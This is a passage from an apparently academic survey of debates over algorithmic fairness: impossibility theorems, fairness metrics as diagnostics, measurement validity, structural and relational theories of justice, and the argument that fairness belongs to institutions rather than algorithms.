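The best argument for this view is that the field's main theorems are conditional. If base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, certain fairness metrics cannot all be satisfied at once. A luck egalitarian and someone who thinks fairness is unimportant both have to accept this. A recommendation requires a further premise, such as that equal false positive rates matter more than predictive parity, and on this view that premise has to come from outside the field.

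Computer scientists can also estimate what a norm would cost. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan compare lending rules using American data from 2003 on the credit scores of 174,047 people. They assume that a bad loan loses six times what a good one earns. A single cut-off score for everyone is more profitable than equalized odds, which is more profitable than equal approval rates. The most profitable rule uses a different cut-off for each racial group. Under that rule, the lender approves creditworthy Asian applicants at twice the rate of creditworthy black applicants. A regulator could use these figures to choose among the rules.

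But the figures already depend on some choices. The textbook concedes that the factor of six is fairly arbitrary. "Creditworthy" means that a person had no account 90 days overdue and no similar black mark, because that is what the data recorded. Profit measures only the lender's gains and losses, so the ranking leaves out what people lose when they are denied loans they would have repaid.

### Four roles for computing

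*Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) defends a modest version of the technical view. Its co-authors include Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who had helped prove one of the impossibility theorems. The paper accepts the criticism that much technical work takes unjust institutions for granted, and it denies that technology can fix injustice by itself, but it argues that computing can still be useful in four roles.

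The first is diagnosis. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial facial analysis systems and found that they performed much worse on women and on people with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM later reported improvements. Abebe and colleagues consider fairness metrics "diagnostics first and foremost", and warn that a diagnostic can turn into a target. If an employer selects one group at less than 80 per cent of the rate for another, American regulators treat this as strong evidence of discrimination. Some employers now make sure they reach 80 per cent but overlook other kinds of bias.

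Computer scientists also act as formalizers, because a program needs an exact goal. Suppose a city can give a subsidy to one of two households. The subsidy would cut the first household's chance of financial ruin from 90 to 85 per cent, or the second's from 40 to 10 per cent. The city should help the second if it wants as few ruined households as possible, but the first if it wants to reduce the risk to whoever is worst off. Abebe and colleagues point out that with more households, these two aims can produce exactly opposite orders of priority.

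A third role is rebuttal, or showing what no tool can do, as the impossibility theorems do. The risk is that people respond to a technical complaint with a technical repair. A company can make facial recognition equally accurate for all races, but this does not address the objection that the police should not use it at all.

The last role is synecdoche, in which a part stands for the whole. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* describes software that American officials use to administer welfare, housing and child protection. Her main concern is poverty, but by writing about software she probably reached many readers who would not have read a book about poverty policy. The danger is that reformers will fix the software without changing the policy.

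The division of labour is hardest to maintain when a goal has to be formalized. A city official who asks for a program to "help the households most at risk" has not chosen between the two formulas and may not know that there are two. Abebe and colleagues hope that the need to be exact will give officials and the public an occasion to argue about what they want. That can happen only if the programmer notices that the choice is moral and goes back to ask the official.

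### Metrics as diagnostics

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan also treat metrics as diagnostics. They write in *Classification* that the criteria are not "constraints that we can optimize for without further thought" but can reveal problems with using machine learning in a particular case. Suppose a lender makes more errors about one group than another. Forcing the error rates to match would not reveal the cause. If the lender has too little data about that group, it should collect more. But *Relative notions of fairness*, the textbook's next chapter, describes a harder case, in which members of one group have insecure jobs and default when they are unexpectedly laid off. More data will not help, because nobody can predict the layoffs when people apply. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think that if the gap in error rates is large, the lender may have to give up prediction altogether.

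The textbook's other reason for caution is that bad systems can satisfy the metrics. In the example of groups A and B, a tool could give everyone in A a score of 0.5 and everyone in B a score of 0.2. The scores would be perfectly calibrated within groups, but a judge could not use them to distinguish between individuals in the same group. Similarly, if a bank discouraged people in one group from applying and a random half of them stayed away, statistical parity, equalized odds and calibration would all be unaffected.

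The paper also rejects the opposite view, that metrics have no moral content. It treats metrics as one component of a fair system, although it concludes that none is "strongly anchored in normative foundations". It describes the impossibility results as revealing moral dilemmas that exist with or without statistics.

This position is more cautious than the one in which a client names a metric and a programmer enforces it. But the technical work still requires moral judgment, because an auditor has to decide which disparities count as symptoms. The textbook says that in bail decisions, a disparity in how often courts detain people who would not have reoffended matters much more than a disparity in how often they release people who would have. That is a moral claim, and it determines which error rate the auditor computes. Treating metrics as diagnostics does make a poor choice of metric less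 harmful, since nobody has to change a decision just to satisfy it.

### Assumptions about what to optimize

Researchers in machine learning state the mathematical assumptions behind a proof because the result may not hold if the assumptions are false. In *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, Cooper (2020) complains that they rarely state their moral assumptions, and that their conclusions can be unfair as a result.

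Cooper's main example is a paper by Dutta and colleagues on whether fairness must reduce accuracy. They distinguished the qualities that a decision should depend on, such as ability, from the recorded data that stand in for them, such as test scores. Because of past differences in opportunity, the data measure these qualities less reliably for disadvantaged groups, so a classifier is less accurate at separating qualified from unqualified people in those groups. Dutta and colleagues measured fairness by Hardt and colleagues' equal opportunity condition and accuracy by a quantity from information theory, and they proved that the two need not conflict under ideal conditions. For real data, they suggested collecting more information about the disadvantaged group only, which improves the results for that group without changing anything for anyone else.

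Cooper accepts the mathematics but objects that collecting data is often a form of surveillance, and that American authorities already watch disadvantaged groups more closely. The proposal places an additional burden on these groups that the equations do not include.

The same objection applies to the new data that would let the tool clear 75 wrongly flagged people in A. To get the data, officials would have to find out more about all 1,000 people in A, including the 400 the tool had already cleared correctly. Whether that is worth doing to spare 75 people a wrong flag depends on what the officials want to know and what else they might do with the information.

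A defender of the division of labour can answer that surveillance is one more harm to include in the model. Cooper recommends much the same approach, in which researchers state such assumptions and vary them to see whether the conclusion still holds. They could cap the number of extra facts that officials may collect and compute the best tool within that cap, which would pose no mathematical difficulty. But somebody has to think of the cap first, and a client who has asked only for equal opportunity has no reason to. Cooper is less convincing about where the limit should be, claiming without argument that extra data collection would "almost certainly not be fair" for mortgages but might be tolerable in healthcare. A mortgage applicant with a short credit history might be glad if the bank counted years of rent payments.

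Researchers could also try to get their values from the public. Srivastava and colleagues surveyed people to find out which metric best matches their idea of fairness in a given setting, and presented the work as purely descriptive. Cooper points out that using the answers to choose a metric assumes that people are good judges of fairness and that they agree. Americans disagree about affirmative action, for example. Whoever runs the survey also has to decide whose opinions count, and whether to give more weight to the people the system will affect.

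### Measuring a contested concept

Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social status. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that computer scientists have the same problem and should use the same methods. They distinguish a construct, the abstract thing one wants to measure, from its operationalization, the measurable quantity that stands in for it.

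For example, American healthcare providers have used software to choose patients for programmes of extra care. The construct was how much care a patient needed, but the software predicted how much the patient would cost. People with poor access to care cost less than others who are equally ill. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one such model and found that only 18 per cent of the patients it picked were black, and that black and white patients with similar costs differed in health. Even a model that predicted costs perfectly could underestimate the needs of patients with poor access to care.

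The test of an operationalization is its construct validity, which is a matter of degree. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects.

| Aspect | What to check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Whether the results look plausible | A respected teacher scores 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
| Content validity | Whether the measure covers the whole construct and nothing else | Arrest records omit many crimes and include false arrests |
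| Convergent validity | Whether it agrees with other sound measures | A teacher with excellent reviews gets a low score |
| Discriminant validity | Whether it accidentally tracks something else | Care costs reflect unequal access to care, and so race |
| Predictive validity | Whether it predicts related facts that went unused | Patients with equal costs differ in health |
| Hypothesis validity | Whether it supports well-founded hypotheses about the construct | Measured by income, rich students have low status but unexpectedly good health |
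| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it | Schools teach to the test |

A fairness metric also operationalizes a construct, fairness. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness "essentially contested", meaning that people understand it in different, sometimes incompatible ways. No single metric can capture all of these understandings, so anyone who proposes one should say which understanding it measures. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about values, and that stating the disagreement mathematically hid the choice from the people most affected.

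This gives the technical view a plausible limit. A dispute is largely technical when people share an understanding of fairness and disagree about how to measure it, but if their understandings differ, they disagree about values and should say so. The framework is still in use. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other systems' output, and *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) focuses on how to define unfairness before anyone labels or scores a system's output.

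However, the boundary is sometimes hard to find. To assess consequential validity, a researcher has to ask "What world do we wish to live in?", which is not really a technical question. It can also be unclear whether people disagree about values or about facts. Jacobs and Wallach treat individual and group fairness as conflicting understandings of fairness, whereas Binns argues that the conflict largely disappears once an employer says why men and women differ in the data. If Binns is right, this apparent clash of values is partly a disagreement about facts, and it took a philosophical argument to show this.

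### Help from the philosophy of science

Deng and Varzi (2019), in *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness*, draw on the philosophy of science and of computer science instead of political philosophy. They begin with abstraction. Programmers like modules they can reuse anywhere, but a fairness constraint that suits hiring may not suit a criminal court. An employer who hires an unsuitable person can dismiss them, whereas a false positive in court may put a harmless person in jail.

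Deng and Varzi's second topic is induction, or reasoning from past cases to new ones. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if observed before a certain time and blue afterwards. Until that time, every green emerald supports "all emeralds are grue" as well as it supports "all emeralds are green", although the two predict different colours later. Data alone therefore cannot determine which pattern a system should extend to new cases, and machine learning generally favours the simplest. Deng and Varzi worry that after twenty years of sexist hiring, the simplest pattern in a company's records will be that women perform worse. Their third topic is measurement. They object, for example, to averaging ratings from 1 to 5 as if the steps between them were equal.

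The hiring example does not really depend on simplicity. Records of whom a company hired do not show how well anyone worked, so a more complicated hypothesis fitted to them could be just as sexist. Jacobs and Wallach describe this problem of measurement. Deng and Varzi's argument also assumes that fairness depends on context, which they support by comparing it to the usefulness of a chair. The assumption is plausible, but it is a claim in moral philosophy, similar to one Walzer had defended. The philosophy of science can help a designer find a hidden assumption, but the designer still needs a moral argument to decide whether to accept it. Deng and Varzi themselves want experts in each area of use to supply the moral requirements before the programming starts.

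### Who checks the definition

A recent critic thinks that computer scientists have taken on too much. Chiodo (2026), in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, the notes for a course at Cambridge, objects that they have set out to define fairness by themselves when philosophers have failed to agree on a definition in thousands of years. (The primer mislabels Dwork and colleagues' definition as demographic parity, another name for statistical parity, although the condition it quotes is a form of individual fairness. The objection does not depend on this.)

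Chiodo also quotes Dwork's reply to a question about who is responsible for ensuring that software does not discriminate: "This is better answered by an ethicist." This is the right answer for someone who believes in the division of labour. Chiodo worries that ethicists are unlikely to understand the mathematical definitions, so they cannot tell whether a definition matches the idea it is supposed to express.

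The primer describes a hypothetical case in which a rejected job applicant sues a company for discrimination. The company tells the judge that it has mathematically proved its algorithm fair, and Chiodo thinks this defence would be almost impossible to challenge. That seems too pessimistic. The company has proved only that its algorithm satisfies the metric it picked, and given the impossibility theorems, an expert for the applicant can usually show that the algorithm violates another well-known metric. ProPublica's reporters challenged COMPAS in much this way. But the applicant would need to find and pay an expert, and if they couldn't, the judge might well take the word "fair" at face value.

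### What a statute would leave open

Many of the field's results, including the impossibility theorems, need no moral premise. Two other examples are the finding in *Classification* that the most accurate possible scores generally violate equalized odds, and a proof by Dwork and others, reported by Chiodo, that combining two individually fair algorithms can produce an unfair one. The word "fair" in that proof is only a label for a mathematical condition.

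Building a tool involves further choices even when the law specifies the metric. Suppose a statute requires equal false positive rates for groups A and B. The programmer still has to decide whether "reoffending" means an arrest or a conviction, and within how many years. If the rate starts out higher in A, there are also at least three ways to comply. The tool could wrongly flag more people in B, it could miss more reoffenders in A, or officials could investigate everyone in A more closely. The statute permits all three, and they harm different people.

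A longer statute could settle these points too, so computer scientists do not have to supply the values themselves. But legislators would first have to know that the choices exist, and they will often depend on the tools' developers to tell them.

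## The view that the field has borrowed the wrong political philosophy

Some critics accept that choosing a fairness metric means taking a position in political philosophy, but they think researchers have borrowed from ideal theory and theories about distributing goods when they needed nonideal theory and theories of social structure. In their view, the field goes wrong by focusing on single decisions, such as whom to release before trial. Even if a statute settled every detail of a risk tool for that decision, nobody applying it would have to ask why more people reoffend in group A, or whether anyone should do something about that.

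### Fairness metrics as small ideal theories

An ideal theorist describes a perfectly just society, judges how unjust actual societies are by their distance from it, and favours policies that reduce that distance. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton 2020) argues that most work in fair machine learning does the same thing on a small scale. Researchers begin with an ideal, for example that race should make no difference to who gets a loan. They write a formula to measure how far a system departs from that ideal, then adjust the system to reduce the gap while losing as little accuracy as possible. In the example of groups A and B, the ideal for someone who favours statistical parity is that the tool flags both groups equally often. The gap is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30, and the task is to bring it to zero.

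The same ideal can be expressed by different formulas. "Race should make no difference" could mean that decisions are statistically independent of race, or that race has no causal effect on them. Fazelpour and Lipton point out that the same case can be fair under one reading and unfair under the other. The causal reading also requires a model of how the data arose, which researchers often lack.

The comparison with ideal theory fits statistical parity better than equalized odds. A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds even in a society where poverty drives half of one group to crime, so the metric describes ideal prediction rather than an ideal society. This doesn't answer the criticism, though, because an ideal of prediction leaves out even more of what might be unjust.

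### What the ideal leaves out

Fazelpour and Lipton raise three objections that philosophers had already made to ideal theory in general. One is that an ideal hides any injustice its author did not think of, along with the history of the injustices it does reveal. If a judge denies parole to everyone, whatever the facts of the case, comparing groups would reveal nothing wrong, even though the judge has ignored every prisoner's right to a proper hearing. Metrics also tend to compare only the groups that discrimination law protects. An audit by race and sex would miss the wrong done by an employer who marks down short or heavy workers for no good reason.

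The neglect of history matters because, as Hardt and colleagues had shown, the same statistics can have different causes. American universities violate statistical parity both between Asian and white students and between black and white students. Asian students are ahead despite past discrimination against them, while black students are behind because of past discrimination against them. A university that enforced parity in both cases would treat the two disparities as the same problem.

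The second objection is that an ideal is a poor guide to action. Anderson's example is race-blindness, which might suit a just society. But if earlier officials used race to hold people back, ignoring it today may leave the damage in place. A decision-maker also can't tell from an ideal which gap to close when closing one widens another.

Fazelpour and Lipton apply this view to the impossibility theorems. A decision-maker controls only the predictions, not the society that produced the data, so it is unsurprising that predictions alone cannot remove every disparity at once. They call the theorems a "frank confirmation" that our world is not an ideal one. That claim is too strong, because the theorems require only imperfect prediction and unequal base rates, and base rates can differ without injustice. Young drivers have more accidents than middle-aged ones, and probably would in a just society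 too.

The third objection is about responsibility. Ideal theorists often assume that nearly everyone does what justice requires, so they say little about who should act when others don't. Suppose schools steer girls away from mathematics and an engineering firm then hires few women. A metric can detect the disparity at the firm, but it can't show how much of it the schools caused or what the firm owes to women whom the schools failed.

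Fazelpour and Lipton instead recommend Anderson's nonideal method, which starts from an actual complaint. Ideals serve as hypotheses about what would solve the problem, and people should revise them if they fail. This method takes far more work than computing a metric, and companies have an incentive to avoid it. Pymetrics, which sells hiring software, described its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" on the basis of statistical parity alone.

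### Closing a gap in graduate admissions

The most persuasive case in the paper comes from experiments by Lipton, Chouldechova and Julian McAuley on admissions to a graduate programme in computer science. They studied methods for admitting men and women at equal rates without looking at anyone's sex. Such a method has to reward other features that women are more likely to have. In the admissions data, one of these was an interest in a subfield that attracts more women.

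Enforcing parity without seeing applicants' sex can go wrong. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply to a department for 80 places. The department admits a quarter of the applicants in human-computer interaction and half of those in machine learning, regardless of sex. It then decides to enforce parity, still without seeing sex. If applicants within a subfield otherwise look alike, it must admit 40 per cent in both subfields.

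| | Women before | Women after | Men before | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-computer interaction | 15 of 60 | 24 of 60 | 5 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Machine learning | 20 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 40 of 80 | 32 of 80 |
| Total | 35 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

The gap has closed, but four fewer women enter machine learning, the subfield where they were scarce. Men still make up two-thirds of its new students, and women three-quarters of those in human-computer interaction. Next year's female applicants also have a new reason to avoid machine learning. A department that could take sex into account could do better by admitting five more women and five fewer men in machine learning, which would produce the same totals.

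In a follow-up paper, *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice* (2022), Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks argue that decisions change the people and data that a system will later handle, including next year's applicants, so a metric computed on old data can be misleading. They would judge a policy by how it is likely to unfold over time, including how well it would hold up if conditions changed. They still think metrics are useful for finding disparities that deserve investigation, which is close to the position of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan.

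### Young's theory of structural injustice

The political theorist Iris Marion Young objected to theories that treat justice as mainly a matter of distribution. She argued that some injustices come from social structures, by which she meant the combination of rules, habits, resources and physical surroundings that opens some options to people and closes others. A structural injustice exists when social processes threaten large groups with domination or deprivation while giving others wide opportunities. There may be nobody to blame, because it can result from many people "acting to pursue their particular goals and interests", mostly within accepted rules.

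Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, applies this to fairness metrics with the story of Mandy, a low-paid single mother in a city where a large technology company has expanded. The company's staff buy up property and rents rise. Mandy's landlord evicts her to renovate and charge more, and every other landlord is doing the same. Under public pressure, the company offers cheap loans through an algorithm that satisfies equal opportunity. Mandy gets the largest loan available, and the company announces that it has put social justice into practice. She still can't afford the rent, so she will probably sink into debt.

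Kasirzadeh's argument that a fair distribution of loans can be largely irrelevant holds even if the algorithm made a mistake in lending to Mandy. Equal opportunity protects applicants who would repay, and a better predictor might have turned her down. But she would then have neither a loan nor a home, and neither decision would change the rents.

Kasirzadeh wants practitioners to adopt Young's account of responsibility, which is about what people should do next and not about whom to blame. Everyone who takes part in an unjust process shares the responsibility for changing it, but how much they should do depends on four things:

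- their power to change the process;
- the privileges they enjoy because of it;
- their interest in changing it;
- their ability to act collectively, for example through a trade union or a student association.

The company in Mandy's city would do poorly on the first two. It should ask whether its expansion is causing the problem before asking which metric its loans satisfy, and it should compare the loans with remedies that don't involve software. Whoever chooses a metric should check whether it adds to structural injustice. An engineer with little influence over the company may still be able to organise with colleagues, and has duties as a citizen as well as an employee.

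Some writers want the field to replace Rawls with Young, but Kasirzadeh treats distributive and structural justice as complements. She leaves the question of how to trade one off against the other to future work, though it is the one practitioners would most like answered.

In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2022) argue that relying on an unsupervised algorithm under structural injustice is procedurally unjust, because the algorithm cannot model in enough detail which cases are relevantly similar. Two applicants with the same exam results may not be relevantly similar if one went to a school without a physics teacher. They think only people can deliberate about such differences. Their objection seems right for an algorithm given only exam results, but one that also had data about schools could take some of these differences into account.

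### Relational equality

Anderson's relational egalitarianism leads to a similar criticism. She writes that justice is "fundamentally a virtue of agents, not a distributive pattern". *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) quotes this line and infers that even individual fairness is not enough, since treating similar people similarly is also a distributive pattern. *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* (2022) applies Anderson's theory to hiring and argues that many objections to algorithms, including to surveillance, are really about unequal relationships. A firm that makes applicants perform for a camera while software scores their faces may be treating them as inferiors, whatever the software's error rates.

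Abeba Birhane applies relational thinking to data science. According to *Five views on the foundations of data science*, Birhane objects to the assumption that fixing bias means finding the one correct pattern in the data. Choosing to look for bias reflects values, and so does choosing not to look or simply modelling existing patterns. Data scientists should therefore seek out people with different knowledge and experience rather than make these choices alone. In the admissions example, a conversation with women in machine learning might have exposed the problem before any student lost a place.

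*The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination* (Naudts 2024) combines relational equality with Young's work. The resulting standard requires, among other things, that people can communicate their needs and experiences in ways that others hear and recognise. A company could meet every parity metric and still fail this standard if it gave rejected applicants no way to reply.

Rafanelli (2022), in *Justice, injustice, and artificial intelligence*, separates such complaints using three main concepts: institutional discrimination, structural injustice and epistemic injustice (wronging people as sources of knowledge). Rafanelli's examples include software for evaluating résumés, and all three concepts could apply to one such tool. The firm's own rules might put women at a disadvantage. Women might also have gaps in their careers because society expects them to care for children. Managers might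 dismiss a woman's complaint about her score because they trust the software more than they trust her. Changing the tool's cut-off could help with the disadvantage created by the firm's rules, but it would not make managers take her complaint seriously.

### Whether reformers need an ideal

Rawls thought that ideal theory comes first, because people need a conception of justice before they can work out how to move toward it. A defender of metrics can similarly argue that without some idea of what a fair tool would be like, it is hard to know whether a change is an improvement.

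The economist Amartya Sen denied that choosing between imperfect options requires a complete ideal. A judge can prefer a tool that jails 50 innocent people to one that jails 100, other things being equal, without knowing what a perfect court would be like. Even a complete ideal would not settle every comparison, because two reforms can fall equally short of it in different respects. Sahlgren's *When the Ideal Does Not Compute* (2024) describes how the field could follow Sen by ranking the models it can build alongside the existing human procedure, instead of demanding zero disparity.

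Ranking has its own weakness, because a series of small improvements can lead away from a better long-term outcome. Sahlgren therefore also describes a "transitional" approach, in which parity remains a distant goal and designers ask which steps towards it are feasible and permissible now. Sahlgren concludes that ideal and nonideal work answer different questions and can support each other. Fazelpour and Lipton could accept much of this, since they object to treating ideals as instructions but keep them as hypotheses.

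Stewart (2024), in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, defends a more direct use of ideals, which is to compare metrics by what each would require if it held for every possible way of dividing people into groups. Some of those groups contain only one person. In a group of one, the share who reoffend is either 0 or 1, and a calibrated score must match it. The ideal behind calibration is therefore perfect prediction. The ideal behind equalized odds is weaker. It requires only one score shared by all reoffenders and one shared by all non-reoffenders, so a tool could meet it even if it scored every reoffender lower than every non-reoffender.

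Stewart suggests that such results can count for or against a metric without being decisive. Stewart replies to Sen that these ideals are relevant to imperfect conditions because they come from the very metrics people use in them, but concedes that the best metric in practice might have a less attractive ideal. A perfect predictor would also still flag 500 people in A and 200 in B, so if injustice caused the difference, the tool would reproduce it. An ideal of accurate assessment may help someone choose a formula, but it can't help them rank reforms to policing or housing.

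### Turning structural theories into tests

The most serious practical complaint about these theories is that it is hard to check whether a system satisfies them. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* admits that relational egalitarians have no equally rigorous account of fairness. *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (2024) notes that research that looks beyond distribution has not focused on modelling particular sources of inequality, especially in markets.

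Several recent projects try to fill the gap. Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, worked with Kiva, a non-profit that arranges small loans for people in underserved communities and uses software to recommend loans. The people they studied had concerns that comparisons between groups did not cover. The researchers turned these concerns into measures that Kiva's staff can monitor and use to start discussions about the system. The solution is modest, because the measures suit one organisation and do not give the system a pass or a fail, but it shows that concerns beyond distribution can be measured.

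*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) proposes a test for the evidence an algorithm uses. It compares a system that detects crimes on live camera footage with one that forecasts crime from historical patterns. Both may make more errors about minorities, and both operate in an unjust society. But footage of a burglary would be evidence of a burglary in any society, whereas the historical patterns may have predictive value only because of structural injustice. Error rates don't capture this difference. To apply the test, however, someone has to say what the data would look like without the injustice, which means describing a more just world. The test therefore still relies on an ideal, but uses it to question evidence rather than to set a target.

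The most ambitious attempt is *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025), by Tang, London and colleagues, including Kasirzadeh. They propose measuring "social determinants", the shared conditions of a place or institution that social forces shape. School funding is a social determinant, but a postcode is not, because a city can improve its schools but not a postcode. Standard datasets usually omit this information, though it can matter a great deal even among people of the same race and sex. In American census data for California, the median income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived.

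Tang and colleagues also prove a theorem about racial quotas in a simplified model of college admissions. Applicants come from a rich region and a poor one, minority applicants are more concentrated in the poor one, and only region affects how well prepared applicants are. A quota can harm non-minority applicants from the poor region by setting a higher bar for them than for minority applicants from the rich region. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants belong to the minority and the college reserves 30 of its 100 places for them. It then admits 15 per cent of minority applicants and 8.75 per cent of the others, a ratio of about 1.7. The theorem implies that this harm will occur unless there is some score that applicants from the rich region reach at least 1.7 times as often as those from the poor region. As the regions become more equal, that condition is harder to meet, so the same quota is more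 likely to do harm.

The model leaves out racial discrimination within a region or a school, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show that quotas are a mistake in general. But it supports the claim that race alone is a poor guide to who is disadvantaged.

Tang and colleagues' medical example has a similar limit. In one American hospital system, white women in poor areas had their first breast cancer screening several years later than white women in rich areas, although the same guideline applied to both. When a simulation gave the poor region the rich region's pattern of screening ages, early detections rose from about 1,367 to 1,461 per 10,000 screenings. The simulation does not identify what delays the screenings, and they say they make no causal claims about it.

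They also suggest a new metric, "social determinant parity", which compares outcomes between areas with different levels of deprivation. It is still a parity metric, so a designer could satisfy it by levelling down. It improves on a comparison by race by directing attention to conditions someone could change, such as access to a clinic, though it does not determine who should pay for the clinic.

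Ferrara's thesis also combines statistical and structural methods, but there "structural" refers to any setting in which relationships shape outcomes, such as social networks and rankings. One of its tests examines how a model reaches its decisions by training a second program to predict people's group from explanations of those decisions. If the predictions are better than chance, the model is treating the groups differently, even if both receive favorable decisions at the same rate. A test like this might reveal that an admissions method reaches parity by rewarding a subfield. An auditor would still need a theory of justice to decide whether the difference in treatment was unjust.

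### One decision in a larger structure

A developer can also reply that they can't change most of the structure. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a bank whose algorithm gives fewer loans to an ethnic minority. The disparity comes from discrimination in schools, housing and workplaces, and it disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history. The algorithm predicts repayment accurately. The bank did not cause the injustice, and lending more to people who can't repay might leave them in Mandy's position.

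Some critics think this is a reason to be more ambitious. Davis and Williams (2026), in *The Injustice of Fairness*, want to replace fairness with repair and redress as the basis of algorithmic ethics. Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, reject both the "maximalists", who say that people should make societies just and not only algorithms, and the "minimalists", who think engineers should attend only to a model's performance. They hold that predictions are subject to their own standard of justice, separate from the one for decisions people make with them. In their view, engineers are responsible for meeting that standard but should be wary of trying to engineer a just society. This gives developers a manageable task, but it leaves others to deal with the bank's accurate predictions and the injustice behind them.

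Nonideal theorists at least have a way to ask how far a developer's duties extend when others fail in theirs. Suppose two lenders in a town each ought to make 50 loans to qualified minority applicants, and one refuses to make any. Sahlgren reports three views philosophers have considered: the other lender still owes 50 loans, it owes 100 to make up the shortfall, or it no longer owes any. Young's four considerations suggest that the answer should vary, and that a national bank could owe more than a small credit union. But a lender has an interest in deciding that it owes less, which is one reason some critics would have public institutions settle such questions.

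## The view that the question belongs to institutions and democratic politics

Arvind Narayanan helped write the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* and later called the work "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment". Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that researchers should ask how the organisations that use algorithms ought to work, instead of asking whether the algorithms are fair. On this view, the public has to decide through politics how much inequality a society should accept, and neither computer scientists nor philosophers can settle that question.

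### Fair algorithms and fair institutions

Narayanan thinks the question "Is this algorithm fair?" can mean two things. If it is about the algorithm's statistics, a researcher can answer it but learns little about what happens to people. If it is about the whole system of people and software that makes the decision, nobody can answer it by studying the algorithm alone. Trying to do so would be a category error, the mistake of applying a concept to the wrong kind of thing, as when someone asks what colour a number is.

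Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, had already called this mistake a "category error". They blamed abstraction, the programmer's habit of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything around it. A risk tool's output is a score, but a defendant cares whether the judge orders detention. If a vendor guarantees that its tool will produce no racial disparity, the guarantee holds only if judges follow the scores. Suppose the tool flags 200 of 1,000 black defendants and 200 of 1,000 white defendants, and a judge detains everyone flagged except 50 white defendants who make a good impression. The tool satisfies statistical parity, yet the court detains 20 per cent of the black defendants and 15 per cent of the white defendants.

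A disparity can appear even when no judge favours either group. Narayanan quotes Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, which found that the introduction of risk scores benefited white defendants more than black ones. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. Within the same county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups.

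| | Released before | Released after |
|---|---|---|
| Rural county (900 white and 100 black defendants) | 50% of each group | 70% of each group |
| Urban county (500 white and 500 black defendants) | 50% of each group | 55% of each group |
| All white defendants | 700 of 1,400 (50%) | 905 of 1,400 (65%) |
| All black defendants | 300 of 600 (50%) | 345 of 600 (58%) |

The reform helps white defendants about twice as much as black defendants, although each county treats the two groups alike. An auditor who examined only the tool would miss this disparity. The state would need release figures for each county to detect it, and would remedy it by changing how urban judges respond to the scores.

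Kentucky is good evidence that a fair tool does not guarantee a fair result, but weaker evidence for Narayanan's further claim that an algorithm's statistics have only a "tenuous bearing" on harm and justice. Where judges do follow the scores, a gap in the tool's error rates becomes a gap in who goes to jail, so the tool is still worth testing. Nobody can model a whole society, so Selbst and colleagues suggest a compromise in which designers include at least one social element in the system they analyse, such as the way judges are likely to use a score.

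Narayanan's essay appears in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, paired with a chapter by Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist at the AI company Hugging Face and a co-author of the history of test fairness. The book's editors, Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli, report that Mitchell considers fair algorithms a morally important aim but holds that no system can be "absolutely and wholly fair". Shea (2026), reviewing the book, quotes her view that fairness "can only be manifested within contexts" and is always fairness with respect to something.

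The two chapters are less opposed than they seem, since both reject the idea that an algorithm can be fair wherever it is used. But Mitchell's position still gives a developer a reason to keep improving a tool for a particular use, much as a doctor can make a patient healthier without making them perfectly healthy. Narayanan would rather the developer studied the organisation that bought the tool. Mitchell's aim has a practical advantage, because a developer at a software company often controls only the tool.

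### What comparisons between groups leave out

Narayanan also objects that researchers mostly compare how groups fare. Even if ProPublica had found equal false positive rates for black and white defendants, courts would still be jailing people for crimes they had not committed and might never commit. Some legal theorists think this wrongs defendants of any race because it does not respect them as people who can choose to obey the law. Defendants may also be unable to understand or challenge their scores, and jailing many people from one neighbourhood can harm the families they leave behind.

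Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, had made a similar complaint. They noted that COMPAS misclassified many defendants in both groups, which is worrying even apart from the gap between the groups. They also objected to calling the theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues proofs of the "impossibility of fairness". The theorems concern only certain statistics, and someone who takes them to rule out fairness itself may conclude that every choice is equally arbitrary. Green and Hu think the theorems rule out easy answers but leave open that some answers are right. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) addresses how officials can use algorithms for equitable reform when any algorithm will violate some attractive principle.

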